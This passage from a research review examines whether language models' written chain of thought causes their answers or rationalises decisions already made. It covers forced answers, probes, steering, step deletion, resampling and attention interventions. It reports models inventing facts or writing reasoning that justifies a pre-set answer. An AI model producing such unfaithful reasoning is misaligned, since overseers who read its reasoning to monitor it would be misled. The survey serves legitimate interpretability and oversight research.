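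Carlon and colleagues also warn that plotting accuracy against the number of tokens can be misleading. On GPQA-Diamond, only 19% of Qwen3-14B's runs were still going after 8,192 tokens. Those runs are probably on harder questions, so an average over only those runs can stay flat or fall even while further reasoning improves individual answers. Carlon and colleagues avoid this by keeping the finished runs in the average.

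### Whether the last switch marks a decision

Carlon and colleagues state that their forced answers measure "which answer is available, not when the model decided". The title of Datta and colleagues' paper makes the stronger claim that models decide early and explain later. A trajectory of forced answers alone can't establish that claim.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection—Extraction Gap*, cut reasoning at 10% of its length and either let the model continue freely or forced an answer. In cases where free continuation gave the correct answer, forcing failed 42% of the time. They conclude that the model has the answer before forcing can elicit it. If the model reasons further when it continues freely, a simpler explanation may be that it works out the answer only then. Either way, a wrong forced answer at 10% doesn't show that the model would have finished with a wrong answer.

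Forced answers can also get worse while the model is making progress. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models that Boppana and colleagues tested, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the reasoning, but the probe's predictions didn't show this drop. The researchers suggest that a forced answer depends too much on what the model is working on at that moment. For example, a model interrupted while checking option B might answer B, but return to C if allowed to finish the check. The forced answers would then switch twice even though the model's underlying answer hadn't changed.

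Formatting can also affect when the answer last changes. In Ballon and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B wrote the typesetting command for a boxed answer in 27% of its chains. When the researchers then forced it to answer with a plain letter, the command pushed it towards "A", and its accuracy fell over the last 10% of the chain. Many of these errors would appear in a trajectory as late changes of answer.

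The wording of the interruption also matters. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-32B with five phrases, such as "So, the answer is:" and "My final answer is:", and measured the entropy, or spread, of the forced answer's probabilities. The rank correlation between the entropies averaged 0.62 across pairs of phrases. The researchers call the measure broadly robust, and the general shape of a trajectory probably is, but with a correlation of 0.62, the exact sentence at which an answer settles could still depend on the phrase. Mo and colleagues also got some different answers from their two wordings late in the reasoning.

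Even after the last real switch in the forced answer, the model may still be checking its answer rather than explaining it. Ivanova and colleagues describe Qwen3-32B counting the ways to assign ice-cream flavours to nine baseball players. It reached 16, then checked its work 13 times without changing the answer. The checks after the first few were almost certainly unnecessary. But a check that finds no mistake leaves the forced answer unchanged, just as an explanation would, and it might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake. Since some answers do change late, a model can't predict which of its checks will be unnecessary.

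#### Predicting confidence from the text

If the text always showed how settled the answer was, a reader could follow the model's progress without forcing anything. Ivanova and colleagues turned this into a prediction task. They gave several methods a partial chain from Qwen3-32B and asked for the entropy of the answer that the model would give if forced at that point. They scored the predictions by

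$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance}}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse than that.

| Method | Questions like those in training | Other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on activations | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the text, no examples | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the text, with examples | 0.24 | −2.28 |

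GPT-5.2 could infer only a little about the model's confidence from the text. The attention probe did better on familiar questions, but every method failed on unfamiliar ones. This may be largely because typical entropy varies so much between question sets. It averaged 0.03 on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 0.45 on a set of logic puzzles, so a method that had learned what is normal for one set would be far off on another even if it ranked the chains correctly. The entropy may also depend partly on the phrase used to interrupt the model and force an answer, in which case no method could predict it perfectly from the reasoning alone.

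A probe that reads the model's activations can estimate when the answer settles without interrupting the reasoning, but it doesn't always agree with the forced answer. In Boppana and colleagues' comparison on MMLU-Redux, when the two differed early in the reasoning, the forced answer was right more often for DeepSeek-R1 and the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS-120B. A probe's accuracy also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. For this reason, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso combined probes with steering, which changes the activations directly.

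## Checking forced answers against activations and edited reasoning

Forcing a model to answer may itself cause it to work out an answer. In the bottles example, a model that has just read the question may not have computed anything yet. Once the experimenter starts its reply with an empty reasoning block and "The answer is", the model has to produce a number, and it may do the sum over those last few tokens. The forced 69 would then match the reasoned 69, even though the model had no answer before it was forced to give one.

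Other tests intervene somewhere else, or not at all, so they can support or undermine what a forced answer suggests.

| Check | What the experimenter changes | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Nothing | Whether information about the answer is present before any reasoning |
| Steering | The model's activations | Whether changing that information changes the answer |
| Editing steps | The written text | Whether the answer depends on a particular step |
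| Resampling | The text from a chosen sentence onwards, which the model writes again | Whether a sentence affects where the reasoning ends up |
| Masking and gradients | Which text the answer can draw on, or nothing | How far the answer depends on the question and how far on the reasoning |

### Reading and steering the answer before the reasoning

Boppana and colleagues' probes followed the answer during the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it before the reasoning began. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them reasoning models, on four sets of questions with two possible answers. For each question they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Their probe is the difference between two averages, one over questions the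 model went on to answer "yes" and one over those it answered "no":

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly the more closely a new question's activations point along $w$. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each range covers the five models.

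| Questions | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained from reasoning, in points | Answers changed when "..." replaced the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
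| Does a conclusion follow logically? | 0.69–0.88 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logic, and Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out those answers while they write. That is plausible, but of the models tested, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic questions and also had the best probe. So a model may still need its reasoning steps even when a probe can read its answer early.

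The fourth column is in effect a forced-answer test, because the researchers added "So, the best answer is:" after the dots. They used 50 questions that each model had answered correctly. The test results differ from the probe results in both directions.

On sport questions, Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers, although the probe reached an AUC of 0.96. It had scored 78% on these questions when asked for the answer alone and 89% with reasoning, so without reasoning it should miss at most about a quarter of the questions it got right with reasoning. The dots probably confused it, and the forced-answer test by itself would have exaggerated how much it needed the reasoning steps.

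On logic, two of the Qwen models changed none of their 50 answers, although their probes reached only about 0.7. The answer may have been present in a form that this simple probe can't detect, or the models may have worked it out only when they reached the prompt for an answer.

#### Why steering is stronger evidence

Steering tests whether the model uses what a probe reads. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $w$ at every token after the prompt:

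$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes towards "no" and a positive one towards "yes". Any large enough push could damage a model's thinking, so the researchers also tried random directions of the same length at right angles to $w$. Pushing along $w$ flipped more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task. The random pushes levelled off at around 50% flips, the rate expected from guessing between two options. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

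The written reasoning often changed with the answer. Sometimes a model invented a fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and argued from it. In other cases it wrote true premises and then contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit but then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

Cox and colleagues argue that invented facts are a sign of intact reasoning, because the model has to choose falsehoods that support the new answer. But when a language model judged a random sample of 200 flipped cases, it found only 47 with invented facts that supported the new answer, and put 40 in the category with true premises. In another 108, the reasoning contained a false premise and the conclusion didn't follow from the premises. These cases became more common as the steering got stronger, so many of the flips probably reflect damaged reasoning.

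In the cases with true premises, the model's early answer seems to influence its final answer without going through the written reasoning. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may only have pushed the model towards the other word. They acknowledge this and note that turning the steering off before the final answer would distinguish the two explanations.

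It is also unclear whether $w$ represents a decision. When Cox and colleagues mapped it to the most similar tokens, they found words such as "impossible" and "inappropriate". The model may have computed an initial assessment of the sentence, which the steering distorted, and then reasoned from that distorted assessment. In that case, its steps would be false but would not rationalize a conclusion it had already reached.

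#### Reasoning models

The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, Cox and colleagues found much weaker probes on every task except anachronisms. Even on anachronisms, where a probe could read the answer, steering barely beat the random directions. The model may still have used the information, because, as *ChainSearch* (2026) points out, a direction that predicts correctness may not be the best one for steering.

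Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a tool. A probe could read the decision with very high confidence before the model replied, in some cases before any reasoning token. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. It also made the models reason for longer, and when the decision flipped, the reasoning often supported the new choice rather than arguing against it. These results fit those of Datta and colleagues, whose forced answers almost never switched when the task was to choose a tool. The two studies used quite different methods, and both suggest that models often settle on this kind of decision early.

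### Removing single steps

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tested 16 models by editing their written reasoning, which doesn't require access to their activations. It removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. The study also gave the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share that produced the original answer.

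| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 88% | 2% | 88% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 40% | 44% | 91% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37% | 61% | 28% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 91% | 5% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 80% | 1% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98% | 9% | 80% |

Claude's necessity rate was at most 15% on all six tasks, while o4-mini's was at least 74% on five of them but 24% on medical questions. The paper concludes that most leading models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes a model use its steps.

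The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. The film-review task has two possible answers, positive and negative, and the review stayed in the prompt. Even a model that guessed would give its original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini did so for 2% of single sentences. Most likely, most of its replies contained no readable answer and the scoring counted them as changed. If so, the study's best evidence for genuine reasoning is an artefact of the scoring.

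Such errors can be large. When the researchers corrected how they extracted answers on a news-classification task, Claude's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

High sufficiency is also ambiguous, because the model can ignore the sentence it receives and judge the review directly. GPT-5.4's 98% sufficiency may show only that it doesn't need reasoning to tell a good review from a bad one. This test is close to a forced answer with one sentence of reasoning added.

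A comparison within each model is more convincing. The researchers wrote artificial reviews with either one clue or several conflicting ones, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Conflicting clues raised necessity from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. An error in reading the answers could produce this pattern only if it affected the two types of review differently. When a model has to weigh conflicting clues, its answer seems to depend more on which of them its written reasoning mentions.

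The paper also uses its estimate for redundant reasoning to defend the low scores. It argues that if GPT-5.4 had several independent routes to each answer, its necessity of 0.1% would imply about 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the estimate only sets an upper limit on necessity, and just two routes that were each enough alone would reduce necessity to zero.

### Regenerating from a chosen sentence

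Deleting a sentence leaves behind later text that may depend on it. In the bottles example, removing "7 × 12 = 84" still leaves "84 − 15 = 69" for the model to copy. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by having the model regenerate everything after the chosen point.

They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, with an average of 144 sentences. To measure the importance of a sentence $S$, they compared two sets of 100 continuations:

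1. In the first set, the chain included $S$ and the model continued from there to a final answer.
2. In the second, the chain stopped just before $S$, so the model wrote a new sentence $T$ and continued.
3. From the second set, they kept only the runs in which $T$ differed in meaning from $S$, since a paraphrase would show nothing.
4. They measured how far the two distributions of final answers lay apart.

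In symbols, the importance of $S$ is

$$I(S) = D_{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with $S$ and without it. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Bogdan and colleagues also forced 100 answers before and after each sentence and compared the distributions of answers. The distributions changed most at calculations, whereas the sentences that mattered most when measured by resampling were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

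One of their problems, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why. The model first assumed that each of the five digits becomes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Suppose the model now writes that it will convert the number to decimal as a check. If forced to answer at that point, it would still answer 20, so the sentence seems to have no effect. But if that check usually leads to 19, the sentence has changed the likely final answer. Forcing answers makes the later calculation look responsible for the change, although the model was bound to do that calculation once it had chosen the plan.

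Resampling has limits too. The study covers 20 chains from one model and leaves out sentences written after more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Its results therefore describe reasoning only while the answer is still undecided, and do not show how much text comes after that point. The method also takes a lot of compute, since an average chain needs over 14,000 continuations at 100 per sentence.

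As a further check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. Attention is the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier text. The results correlated with those of resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but only weakly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because blocking measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. Even so, relying on either method to judge the importance of one particular sentence would be risky.

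### When the whole and its parts disagree

A model that can answer without its chain of thought may still be misled by a mistake in it. On the anachronism questions in Cox and colleagues' study, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 14% of answers, while replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed at least 52%.

Conversely, a model might need written reasoning to solve a problem but do the calculation twice, so that removing any one line doesn't change the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* uses the term "scaffolding" for reasoning that helps as a whole even though no single step matters. Its main example is Kimi-K2.5, which scored 96% on GSM8K with reasoning and 2% when asked for the answer alone.

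That example is doubtful, though. With three other prompts for a direct answer, Kimi scored 0% on the film reviews, where guessing would give about 50%. It almost certainly failed to return readable answers, so its GSM8K score without reasoning may be meaningless as well. Scaffolding is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it needs to come from forced answers that someone has checked.

Decisions about whether to comply with a request may combine both patterns. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that in four reasoning models, most stretches of the reasoning had little effect on whether the model finally refused. The decision usually followed the direction set by the first few sentences, and the paper concludes that the thinking is largely post-hoc rationalisation. Yet turning thinking on also shifted the balance of errors, making three of the models too willing to comply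 and GPT-OSS-20B too willing to refuse. The reasoning must therefore have changed some decisions, perhaps in its opening sentences.

### Measuring what the answer depends on

Jia and colleagues define three properties of a chain of thought $C$ that comes between a prompt $P$ and an answer $A$:

- It is sufficient if the answer is nearly certain once $C$ is known, so that the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
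- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once $C$ is known, so that the mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing $C$ changes the answer.

To measure sufficiency, they show the reasoning to a separate model and record how uncertain it is about the answer. Using another model avoids asking the one that wrote the text to judge it. For necessity they have two measures. The first blocks the answer's attention to the reasoning and compares the answer probabilities with the usual ones:

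$$N_{\text{mask}} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

The second leaves everything in place. It calculates how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token, written $g_t$, and takes the reasoning's share of the total:

$$N_{\text{grad}} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

The first is close to a forced-answer test, since both examine what happens when the answer can't draw on the steps. The second examines what the answer responds to when the steps are present.

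The two can disagree about the bottles. Suppose the model gives 69 a probability of 95% from the question alone and 97% after its reasoning. With all other answers grouped together,

$$N_{\text{mask}} = 0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.95} + 0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.05} \approx 0.005$$

which is almost nothing, and a forced answer would also be 69. But if the model took its final answer from the line "84 − 15 = 69", most of the sensitivity might lie in that line, and $N_{\text{grad}}$ could be 0.8. The model would be using steps that it doesn't need.

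This may explain why the gradient and masking measures gave opposite rankings when Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so in 54.3%, so they took Qwen3-8B to be more faithful. The gradient measure also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but the masking measure ranked it lower. Jia and colleagues conclude that masking is biased and unreliable by itself.

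However, the hint was in the prompt, so a model could take the hinted answer directly from there. Hiding the reasoning would then have little effect on the answer, even if the reasoning openly discussed the hint. The masking measure may have correctly identified which model relied less on its written reasoning, and failed only to measure honesty about the hint.

Jia and colleagues also tested which copy of a hint a model follows when the hint appears in both the prompt and the reasoning. They changed one copy at a time and compared the effects on the answer. The model was being trained on arithmetic with reinforcement learning, and the hint was right 75% of the time. As training went on, the copy in the prompt increasingly outweighed the copy in the reasoning. When the researchers let only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the training updates, the copy in the reasoning kept at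 least about as much influence as the copy in the prompt. How much a model relies on its written reasoning can change during training, even on the same task.

The gradient measure only describes how an answer responds to a very small change. A large change might still alter an answer that small changes don't affect. Jia and colleagues describe all their measures as diagnostics, not as definitive tests of what caused an answer.

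### When the test changes the mechanism

All the intervention tests depend on the assumption that the model otherwise works normally. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found evidence against this. They gave GPT-OSS-20B sums of two three-digit numbers, put its reasoning into a standard form and changed one digit in a step. For example, "511 + 30 =" became "611 + 30 =". If the model relied on the text, it should have written 641 next. On average across the steps they tested, it gave the result that followed from the altered text only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the original sum about half the time.

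The obvious conclusion is that the text was partly for show. But when the researchers let the model continue after an edit, it usually dealt with the error. They labelled 60 continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added a step that made the error harmless | 10.0% |
| Gave the right answer despite its own reasoning | 13.3% |

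The third kind can be ingenious. For example, after an edit changed 100 to 500, the model wrote "252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325", which is correct but an unnatural step. Kang and colleagues count the last two kinds as justification of an answer the model already had. They caution that a correction could also be justification, if the model detected the error only because it already had the sum.

Kang and colleagues then asked whether the model had stopped relying on the step because they had edited it. They recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other, unedited sums and imposed those patterns on the edited runs, so that the model had to read the altered number as it would a normal one. For the step they studied most closely, the model then followed the altered text 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it was free to adjust its attention. When they imposed attention patterns from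 other edited runs instead, it followed the altered text 14.7% of the time, so imposing a pattern was not enough by itself to produce the increase.

The model seems to use this step normally but rely on other information when the number is wrong. An ordinary edit test would have made it look as if the model mostly ignored the step. The model followed the altered number mainly when the researchers changed it in the middle layers, 5 to 19. They suggest that after an earlier change the model can still detect the error, while a later change comes after the output is already determined.

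The experiment tested only one model on easy sums, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. Imposing attention patterns could also make the model rely on a number more than it usually would. Still, the result matters for the step-removal scores in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, which are valid only if the model treats the shortened reasoning as genuine. The paper acknowledges this assumption and defends it on the grounds that shuffling the sentences gave consistent results, but a model could also compensate for shuffled text.

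#### What an experimenter can still do

The same objection applies to forced answers, since emptying the reasoning block is a much bigger change than altering a digit. When the model compensates for either change, the reasoning steps look less important than they are. Because both tests share this bias, a matching forced answer and an edit with no effect are not independent evidence that reasoning is post-hoc. Zhao and colleagues force an answer to measure the effect of each edit, so their step scores are even less independent of forced-answer results.

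Steering can produce the opposite error, making a representation seem to matter when it doesn't. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened because changing a representation activated a normally dormant route. Flipping an answer by steering along a direction therefore shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that it usually does.

The model is less likely to compensate for resampled text, because it generated that text itself. Macar and colleagues' weak results with off-policy sentences are consistent with this. Probing ordinary runs avoids the problem, but it can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. If a probe can predict the answer before the reasoning begins, steering changes that answer, and resampling the reasoning does not, the evidence for an early decision is much stronger than a matching forced answer alone.

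A more careful edit only partly helps. In the bottles example, changing 84 to 94 contradicts "7 × 12" on the same line. Changing the whole line to "8 × 12 = 96" removes that error but contradicts the question, which mentions 7 crates. Changing the question to match would remove the last contradiction, but then the question and the edited reasoning would lead to the same answer, and the test couldn't show which one the model followed. The test requires the two to disagree, and the model may detect the disagreement.

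Comparing attention in edited and unedited runs can show whether the edit changed how the model reads the text. Like probing and steering, this requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial systems. For those systems, a large effect from a plausible edit is informative, but a lack of effect is much harder to interpret.
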